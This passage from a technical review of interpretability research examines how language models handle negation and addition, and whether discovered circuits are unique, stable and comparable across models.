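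The table gives results for six open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last column shows negative accuracy after an intervention on the later attention layers.

| Model | Positive accuracy (%) | Negative accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Negative accuracy with late attention restricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
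| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Llama responds to the word "not", even though its negative accuracy of 50.5% is close to chance. If it ignored the word, it would prefer "frog" in both prompts and get only about 5% of the negated ones right. The negation therefore reverses its preference on at least 45% of the pairs, and on most of the others it moves the preference in the right direction without reversing it.

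But sensitivity is an easy test to pass. The model strongly prefers "frog" after "indeed", so anything that weakens this preference counts as a success, even if the model only becomes less certain. Some of the difference could also come from "indeed" raising the score of "frog". To check that the result depends on the choice of answers, Zhou and colleagues substituted random pairs of tokens 500 times. The average shift was larger for the real answers (p < 0.002), but this doesn't show how much of the shift is negation.

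To find out why the right preference so often fails to determine the output, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. Starting at layer 17 of 32 raised Llama's negative accuracy to 67.8%. Positive accuracy was already close to normal with that starting layer, so the restriction didn't simply replace errors on negative prompts with errors on positive ones. They conclude that some late heads implement a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negates it.

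The 67.8% is the best result from all the starting layers tested, so it probably overstates what the same restriction would achieve on new questions. Even with the restriction, the model answers nearly a third of the negated prompts wrong. Late attention accounts for some of the errors, but the earlier layers don't negate reliably even when nothing interferes.

### Suppressing Y or constructing "not Y"

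Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could answer the negated prompt. It could promote animals in general and then lower the scores of the amphibians (suppression), or it could first form a representation of "not an amphibian", which then promotes alternatives such as mammals (construction). Suppression has some precedent, because the negative name movers in GPT-2's John and Mary circuit show that heads can suppress a word they attend to.

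Both hypotheses require information about "not" to reach Y, the phrase it negates. In Llama, a linear classifier at the last token of Y predicted with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 4 whether Y was negated. This makes later composition possible, but the classifier would succeed equally well if the model stored only a mark for "not" beside an unchanged Y.

Zhou and colleagues next looked for the layers that carry the information to the end of the prompt. They replaced the attention outputs at the last token of a negated prompt with those from the positive prompt, a few adjacent layers at a time. They held attention patterns fixed elsewhere and counted how often the model's preference switched to the positive answer. They also ran each negated prompt with attention restricted in the same kind of window. Both methods showed that the layers around layer 14 were important in Llama, and both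 gave a similar result for the middle layers of Mistral. But restricting attention around layer 17 improved Llama's accuracy, which fits the shortcut explanation.

These interventions don't distinguish suppression from construction. Lowering the "frog" logit by 2 has the same effect on the logit difference as raising the "dog" logit by 2, and either change would disappear if the middle layers stopped passing on "not Y".

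Zhou and colleagues therefore used the logit lens to see which words the attention outputs promote. The outputs promoted "solid" when the prompt negated "gas", and "inland" when it negated "located near the ocean". To count such cases, they took the ten most promoted tokens at each of layers 10 to 18 and used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to identify any related to "not Y". It found at least one for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the most suppressed tokens, it found words related to Y for just over 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

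The difference is the main evidence that construction dominates, but the comparison isn't quite even because there are usually many more ways to be outside Y than inside it. A list of 90 tokens is therefore more likely to contain a match for "not Y" by chance. Running the same annotator on the positive prompts would show how often this happens, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control. The counts also don't measure the size of each effect, and one strongly suppressed "frog" could affect the answer more than several weakly promoted mammals.

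They also looked for sparse autoencoder features in later MLP blocks that favour the negative answer. They calculated how much each feature adds to logit(dog) − logit(frog) on the negated prompt, then compared that with its contribution on the positive prompt, or on the negated prompt with attention restricted. They inspected about 50 features by hand for each of roughly 20 prompts and found interpretable promoting features for eight of the prompts. For operating systems that are not open source, for example, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The words the features suppressed were mostly uninterpretable.

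These examples support construction on some prompts, since the features contribute more when the prompt contains a negation. In the other cases, the features made no sense or the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounted for the effect. Failing to find readable suppressed words is only weak evidence against suppression, because a model can lower the score of "frog" through a direction whose other effects look meaningless.

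Overall, the evidence supports the claim that both processes occur, but it is less convincing about their relative importance. A better test would split each attention output into the part that raises the negative answers and the part that lowers the positive ones, then remove one part at a time.

The result the model constructs is also narrower than logical "not". "Solid" is only one alternative to "gas", and "America" only one alternative to "in Asia". An operator that returns a familiar alternative from the same category would do well on these prompts without representing everything outside Y. Zhou and colleagues tested only explicit markers such as "not" and "cannot", leaving out words such as "unhappy" and "seldom".

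### The GPT-2 study

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, locate negation in the middle of a much smaller model. They generated 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates and calculated

Negation Effect Score = log P(target | affirmative text) − log P(target | negated text)

Both cases use the same target word. If "France" has a probability of 0.20 after "Paris is the capital of" and 0.05 after "Paris is not the capital of", the score is log 4, or about 1.39.

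By this formula, a positive score means that the negation made the target less likely, which is the right response in the example above. Al Mofael and colleagues instead treat a positive score as a failure to process negation. They report a failure rate of 100% for their sentences about capitals, although the average score was 2.04, which means that "not" made the target nearly eight times less likely. In other templates, the right response is unclear. One person can dislike the same foods that another person likes, so "likes" and "does not like" needn't favour different words.

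The causal experiments used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They copied the attention output at the last token of the affirmative text into the negated run, first one layer at a time and then one head at a time. The effect was largest in layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and the heads with the largest effects were head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. Removing random heads had little effect, so the selected heads seem to matter for these predictions.

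The function of these heads is much less clear. The average score on this template was positive, so copying their affirmative activations into the negated run should make the target more likely again and lower the score. Instead, the patches raised it, as did zeroing the heads and a "rescue" that inserted their affirmative activations after zeroing. By the published formula, all three changes made the target less likely in the negated sentence.

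Al Mofael and colleagues interpret these increases as a drift towards the affirmative meaning. That interpretation would make sense if the formula's sign were reversed, but "not" would then make the capitals nearly eight times more likely, which would be strange. With the sign as printed, a simpler interpretation is that the heads help GPT-2 predict the target in both kinds of sentence.

The effect also did not carry over to xNot360, an existing set of negated sentences. Removing the eight selected heads changed the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. This change was in the opposite direction from the original test and amounted to less than a 1% change in the target's probability. The rescue brought the score to 0.764. These changes are too small to be evidence of a general negation circuit.

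The two studies should not be treated as describing one operator, because their tasks differ. In the Llama and Mistral study, the model has read the whole negated phrase and has to name something outside it. In the GPT-2 study, the target is a word inside the negated statement, and the score measures only how much less or more likely that word becomes. Both studies point to middle layers, but many functions depend on those layers, and neither study transferred its mechanism to the other's task.

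### Many small rules for addition

The right answer is clearer for addition than for negation, but how models compute it is equally uncertain. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models combine many approximate rules instead of following one procedure. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each operand and result fit in a single token.

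Activation patching revealed a few heads that copy the operands and operator to the last token, followed by MLP blocks that promote the answer. With every component outside this circuit set to its average activation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late MLP block were enough to keep faithfulness high.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. Many neurons followed simple patterns. One in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and its output raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first operand was even or when the result had a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

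Such rules could together identify an answer. Suppose three neurons are active for "226 − 68 =". One favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and the third favours results from 140 to 160. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178 as the best candidates, and the third singles out 158, although none of the neurons subtracts 68 from 226 on its own.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule. This figure alone isn't strong evidence, because the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and a match required only a 60% overlap in the prompts. The ablations are more informative. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules relevant to a prompt hurt performance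 more than removing the same number from irrelevant rules.

On average, prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons matching the prompts it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less total support. This suggests that the model adds up partial evidence for each candidate answer and makes some errors because the evidence for the correct answer is too weak.

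### Addition by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a more unified computation. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Most of the detailed analysis is of GPT-J, whose MLP blocks are simpler.

They found that the activation for a number a is close to a linear combination of

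a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine values places the number on a circle, and its position repeats every T numbers. Together with the linear term, the circles form a shape called a generalised helix.

A model could add on these circles by adding angles. For 37 + 45, the position on the T = 10 circle starts at 0.7 of a turn and moves another 0.5, ending at 1.2 turns, the position for numbers ending in 2. On the T = 100 circle, it moves from 0.37 to 0.82 of a turn, the position for 82. In principle, the T = 100 circle is enough to determine this answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 0.01 of a turn apart, so circles with smaller T make the result more robust to noise.

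To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched their fitted helix in place of the activation at the first operand. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of parameters. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect, so the form isn't flexible enough to work with any ordering of the numbers.

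Their proposed sequence for GPT-J starts with attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, which bring the two operands to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into the answer. They didn't isolate the calculation that produces the new helix. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but finding a + b in one layer and its arguments in earlier ones doesn't establish which calculation connects them. The helix for a + b also explained the last token less well in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses a modified method because its MLP blocks multiply two inputs together.

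GPT-J's mistakes fit a representation made of circles. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a strong period of 10 in the model's logits, so a number 10 away from the right answer also gets a high logit. Failed carries are an unlikely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits needed a carry.

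### Lookup features, and what happens with larger numbers

The third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. In these graphs, as in the work of Ameisen and colleagues, the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP blocks. According to an online review of the paper, the graphs for addition contain "lookup table" features. One feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

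Such a feature implements one entry in an addition table. It would respond to both 6 + 9 and 36 + 59, so other features have to supply the size of the result. The lookup feature resembles one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, but it could also be a way of reading two circles with a period of 10. An attribution graph doesn't show which description is better.

The accounts suggest different errors for numbers outside the tested range. The last column in the table below is an inference from each mechanism, not an experimental result.

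| Account | Where the evidence comes from | What to expect with larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules | Four open models, with results up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | Too little support for the right answer where no learned rule applies |
| Rotation | Three open models, with operands from 0 to 99 | Confusion between numbers 100 apart |
| Last-digit lookup | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A correct last digit with errors elsewhere |

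The prediction for rotation follows from the four periods. They all divide 100, so 30 and 130 have the same position on every circle and only the straight-line term separates them. GPT-J's representations also change abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to smaller numbers may not fit larger ones.

When numbers span several tokens, a model answering 1,600 + 1,500 has to write the leading 3 before the digits to its right, although the 3 depends on the carry from 600 + 500. A person adding on paper avoids this problem by starting from the right. A circuit that adds single-token numbers doesn't explain how a model handles the carry, and Nikankin and colleagues expect that models with a separate token for each digit might use a different mechanism even for smaller sums.

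### The same neurons in two accounts

Rule-based and circular descriptions can apply to the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 follows a rule, and its response also has a period of 10. It is still disputed whether the neurons are a loose collection of clues or combine in an organised way.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" They used distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last token. In the questions about time, they could swap each argument separately with more than 95% accuracy just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after that block, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer now worked almost perfectly.

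We would expect this change if the block combines the arguments, because otherwise swapping the separate arguments would have kept working. The evidence is weaker for ordinary addition, where argument swaps were only about 60% accurate at that point.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the block whose output weights point into the subspace that holds the answer. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in the block. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors when both numbers were large, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

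The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output weights align with the circle that has the same period as its activation. The outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. In "four hours after 18:00", for example, the period-10 group points to 2, because the sum, 22, ends in 2. Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd from even sums, and removing them shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

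Each neuron still follows a simple pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues found, but together the patterns encode a number on several circles. The gated MLP may also supply part of the calculation that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each neuron multiplies two signals, and in about 17 of the 28, one signal depends on the starting month or hour and the other on the amount to add. Products of this kind appear in the trigonometric identity above, but in ordinary addition both signals depend on both numbers, so the match isn't exact.

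The reconciliation covers one layer of one model. To steer the model to a different sum using the circles alone, the researchers had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests that other information also affects the answer. They didn't test subtraction questions such as "four months before July".

### A correct sum with a wrong answer

The questions about months let us compare the textbook operation directly with the model's. Months repeat every 12, and Llama arranges them on a circle at the token where a month appears. A natural hypothesis is that it answers by moving six places round that circle from August. A small model trained on modular addition can work in a similar way. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the inputs to the neurons that add two numbers closely match sums of cosines whose periods come from the modulus.

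Llama seems to use a different method. Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the arguments. When they moved the activation at layer 18 from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Moving the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made it answer "February". The model evidently treats August as 8, adds 6 without reducing modulo 12, and later converts 14 to February. It performs poorly when asked to do modular arithmetic explicitly.

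These patches move a completed sum rather than the instruction to add, so they don't by themselves show that the two tasks share an operator. The evidence for a shared operator comes from the neurons. The criterion that picked out 28 neurons for addition also picked out 16 of those 28 for months and 15 for weekdays, and their activations follow similar patterns across sums in the different tasks. The patched model also sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The circles predict this confusion between numbers 100 apart, though here it appeared under patching rather than in an ordinary calculation.

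Llama can add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month. It gives a wrong answer to "twenty months after October", where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 and the right month is June. Feucht and colleagues took activations from months questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved them into ordinary addition problems. The correct sum for the months question appeared in 63% of cases. If we scored only the final answers, we would count all of these cases as failures to add.

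The negation results have a similar structure, but the hidden operation is less well defined. A shift from "frog" towards "dog" can come from constructing an alternative, suppressing amphibians or becoming less certain, whereas a sum of 30 is either present or not. Finding the correct sum as an intermediate value is therefore much stronger evidence that the model performed the operation and then lost the answer.

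## Whether the circuit found is the only one

Some neurons that Llama uses for addition fit two descriptions, one based on many small rules and the other on rotation around circles. Any claim to have found an operator can face this problem, because a second circuit or algorithm might pass every test that the first one passed. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to neural networks and ask whether the usual criteria for explanations ever allow only one explanation.

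### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the possible circuits in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one input is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Explaining the network means identifying which gates it uses and which neurons implement them.

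The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate. A single neuron often allows more than one reading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. With a cut-off between 0 and 1 the neuron computes "or", and with a cut-off between 1 and 2 it computes "and". The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

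They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its steps under interchange interventions. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore didn't show which algorithm the network uses or where it runs. Sutter and colleagues had shown that arbitrarily complex maps can align almost any algorithm with a network, but the maps here are simple and only sort the activations of a few neurons into 0s and 1s.

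The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic gates and random seeds. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. These counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped the largest circuits.

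The totals overstate the ambiguity, because a circuit that still works after gaining a harmless connection is counted again as another circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models perform many more tasks, which could reduce the ambiguity, but they are also much larger, which could increase it. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network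 has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

### Repeating the search on new data

A researcher can at least repeat the search in a language model and see whether it returns the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. The search averages each connection's effect over the available prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages, so a different sample can produce a different circuit.

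When the connections of GPT-2 small were patched one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, even with exact patching. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model and some from the approximation.

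To see how this affects whole circuits, the researchers used bootstrap resampling. They drew a new dataset from the original prompts, allowing some prompts to appear more than once and others not at all, and ran the whole search again. They did this 100 times and measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped:

Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

The average index was 0.561 across GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks (John and Mary, greater-than and subject–verb agreement). Two circuits of the same size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799, although this figure doesn't include subject–verb agreement.

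Search settings can affect which circuit is found even more than the data does. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges. One version summed the scores across prompts and the other took their median, and they replaced removed activations with different values. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, yet they shared only three edges.

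The lowest overlap in the study, 0.071, is less informative because the circuits compared look more like the results of failed searches than competing explanations. They come from the John and Mary task, had between 3 and 12 edges, and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit should also report:

- the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples
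- how the circuit changes with the search method and its settings
- how it changes with the kind or strength of corruption

They tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also stress that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because more data or a better estimator might make the searches agree. Since the index counts every edge equally, it could be low even if a few important edges recur in every search and many unimportant ones vary.

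### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits compute different things. The model's task is to copy a token. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whichever words appear, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task.

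They divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands, matched for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits seem to specialise when they are compared by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. In the 1.4-billion model, only 15% of all the edges found appeared in every condition. A researcher who ran one search on rare words and another on common ones could easily conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

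The researchers tested this by taking the edges that all five conditions shared and adding the edges found in only one band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other conditions, or 97% as much. The same number of random edges added only 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself, so edges that looked specific to one band helped almost as much with the others.

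The edges shared by all five conditions alone kept 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model and only 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This suggests that the models have several interchangeable routes, like the inputs to an OR gate, and that each search keeps a somewhat different selection of them.

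Swapping activations supported the same conclusion without relying on the circuits. The researchers moved the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output matched the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Some results fit the conclusion less well. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the extra edges in the circuits for rare words, which is plausible, but the circuits are still not freely interchangeable. Circuits also had a small advantage, 1.6 to 2.9 points, on the band where the search had found their edges. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced removed activations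 with zeros, but zeros also reduced accuracy in the larger models to almost nothing, which left little room for any advantage to show.

In a smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly between bands, but those for rare words were no longer consistently larger. The results on both tasks leave open the possibility of specialisation at a finer level, because ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions, and the search would not detect the difference.

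### Scoring by component or by connection

The researchers would have missed much of this if they had scored the circuits in the usual way. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and a search keeps only the connection from A to B. Edge-level scoring leaves that connection intact and corrupts the other two. Node-level scoring, which the paper calls source-level, keeps everything A sends because A belongs to the circuit, so it restores the two connections the search rejected.

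For the edges that all five conditions shared in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 12% with edge-level scoring and 85 points higher with node-level scoring. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A high node-level score can show that the right components are present, but it is little evidence that the search found the right connections between them. A circuit is defined partly by its connections, so testing the published circuit requires edge-level scoring.

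### Would the method notice a real difference?

The result for word frequency is informative only if the tests can also show that circuits are not interchangeable. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task where they knew whether the circuits were interchangeable. Each prompt begins with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier copy of the last token and give the token that followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

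Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed that in six of them the rules depended on different parts. Removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers ran the same circuit search on these six.

| Measure | Word frequency, Pythia-1.4B | Two rules, six small models |
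|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap within a condition (Jaccard) | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Edge overlap between conditions (Jaccard) | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, relative to their own condition | 97% | −6% |

In the last row, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect different mechanisms. But this was an easy case, because the model copies with its heads and recalls with its MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model would be much harder to separate if they shared most of their components.

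A researcher should run each of two circuits on the other's prompts before claiming that they carry out different operators. The paper also recommends running at least three separate searches and keeping only the edges that most of them find.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

These tests compare circuits within one model. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use the same algorithm, without first working out what it is. If they do, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. The method starts from the observation that one algorithm has many possible implementations, so it compares groups of models instead of a single pair. The procedure, called Congruity, works as follows:

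1. Make two variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Call them A and A′ for the first model, and B and B′ for the second.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and save their activations.
3. Score 1 if A is at least as close to A′ as it is to B, and 0 otherwise.
4. Score 1 if B is at least as close to B′ as it is to A, and 0 otherwise.
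5. Repeat n times and add up the scores to get s.

The distance between two variants depends on how accurately a linear function can predict each one's activations from the other's. The final score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If both models use the same algorithm, A should be equally likely to resemble B or A′ more closely. About half of the 2n comparisons then score 1, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If the algorithms differ, each variant always resembles its sibling more, so s is 2n and congruity is 0. With n = 100 repetitions and a total score of s = 150, congruity is 1 − |1.5 − 1| = 0.5.

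Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on a task with known algorithms: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand as transformers, four that sort the list and two that count its elements, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it seems to measure degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

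Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John and Mary task. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

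The method doesn't require researchers to name the algorithm, but it still requires a circuit, because they have to know which components are safe to change. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits. If such a circuit leaves out a backup route, changing the components treated as outside it may alter the algorithm that the variants are supposed to preserve. The method is therefore still subject to the problem of non-unique circuits.

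Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds that relate differences between algorithms to differences between activations. The proofs assume that:

- the two models give similar outputs on the task
- small changes to a circuit cause proportionately small changes in the activations
- the activations retain the information needed to measure the distance between implementations

The bounds are tightest when the activations have a simple linear relation to the output. They are loose for a very abstract algorithm, because its implementations can differ greatly.

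Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its ability to name parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48, slightly higher than the average between two sorting algorithms. Without calibration for the task, a score near 0.5 could mean that two models share part of an algorithm or only that their activations are broadly similar.

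### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Readers can judge these ambiguities more easily if researchers state the assumptions behind their conclusions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls on researchers who make causal claims to list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would support the stated mechanism and not a rival. The practice comes from economics, where a paper that claims a policy caused an outcome normally explains why other causes can't account for it. *Position* argues that interpretability papers often report a good score instead.

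| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption that the evidence doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The patch doesn't work through a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with learned features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | High IIA | The search found a real alignment instead of creating one |
| Probing with ablation | Damage, or lack of it | The information is in one place and the ablation removes all of it |

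Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including the ones by Wang, Conmy, Geiger, Makelov and their colleagues discussed earlier. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partly. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, distinguished the score from the claim, and both were written to expose weaknesses in existing methods.

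The audit is weaker evidence than these counts suggest. One person coded the papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately, and some of the judgements seem harsh. For example, Lin and Liu list completeness among the assumptions behind a circuit claim, and record no attempt by Wang and colleagues to test such assumptions. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would show their circuit was incomplete, and reported finding some. Lin and Liu also say that circuit has 10 heads, when it has 26.

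A second audit covered 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely show whether the main text has such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on the audit. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, and to list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors should test each main assumption, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would remain of the claim if the assumption failed.

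If a researcher claims that one head carries the instruction "add", the list of assumptions might include that no other head carries it too. The researcher could test this by ablating the head together with its likely substitutes. If the assumption failed, the researcher could still say that the head helps carry the instruction, but not that the model depends on that head alone.

Lin and Liu respond to the objection that such sections would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should look for specific assumptions and ways to test them. They also reply that researchers who see interpretability as engineering, with no need for causal standards, can describe their results without causal language.

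### When several descriptions are useful

It may not matter that an explanation isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues (2025) describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation has to help people predict or control a system but needn't be the only one that does. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument when they defended distributed alignment search (DAS) against the charge that it produces illusions. They argued that a direction that reliably predicts and changes the model's answers is useful even if the model normally relies on another route.

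Whether finding one circuit is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Any accurate circuit is enough to predict a model's answers on familiar prompts. But to stop the model from performing an operation, a researcher needs to find every circuit that performs it, because disabling one of two interchangeable circuits may change nothing.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria for those who want a single explanation. One is to require the explanation to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving out each part it ignores. Another is to test the explanation in several independent ways, as neuroscientists do. Méloux and colleagues accept that some ambiguity may remain under any criteria.

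Two descriptions that make the same predictions on the tested prompts may make different ones on other prompts. For example, the rotation and rule-based accounts of addition predict different errors for larger numbers. Until someone tests those predictions, both descriptions can be useful for small sums, but neither justifies a claim about how the model adds larger numbers.
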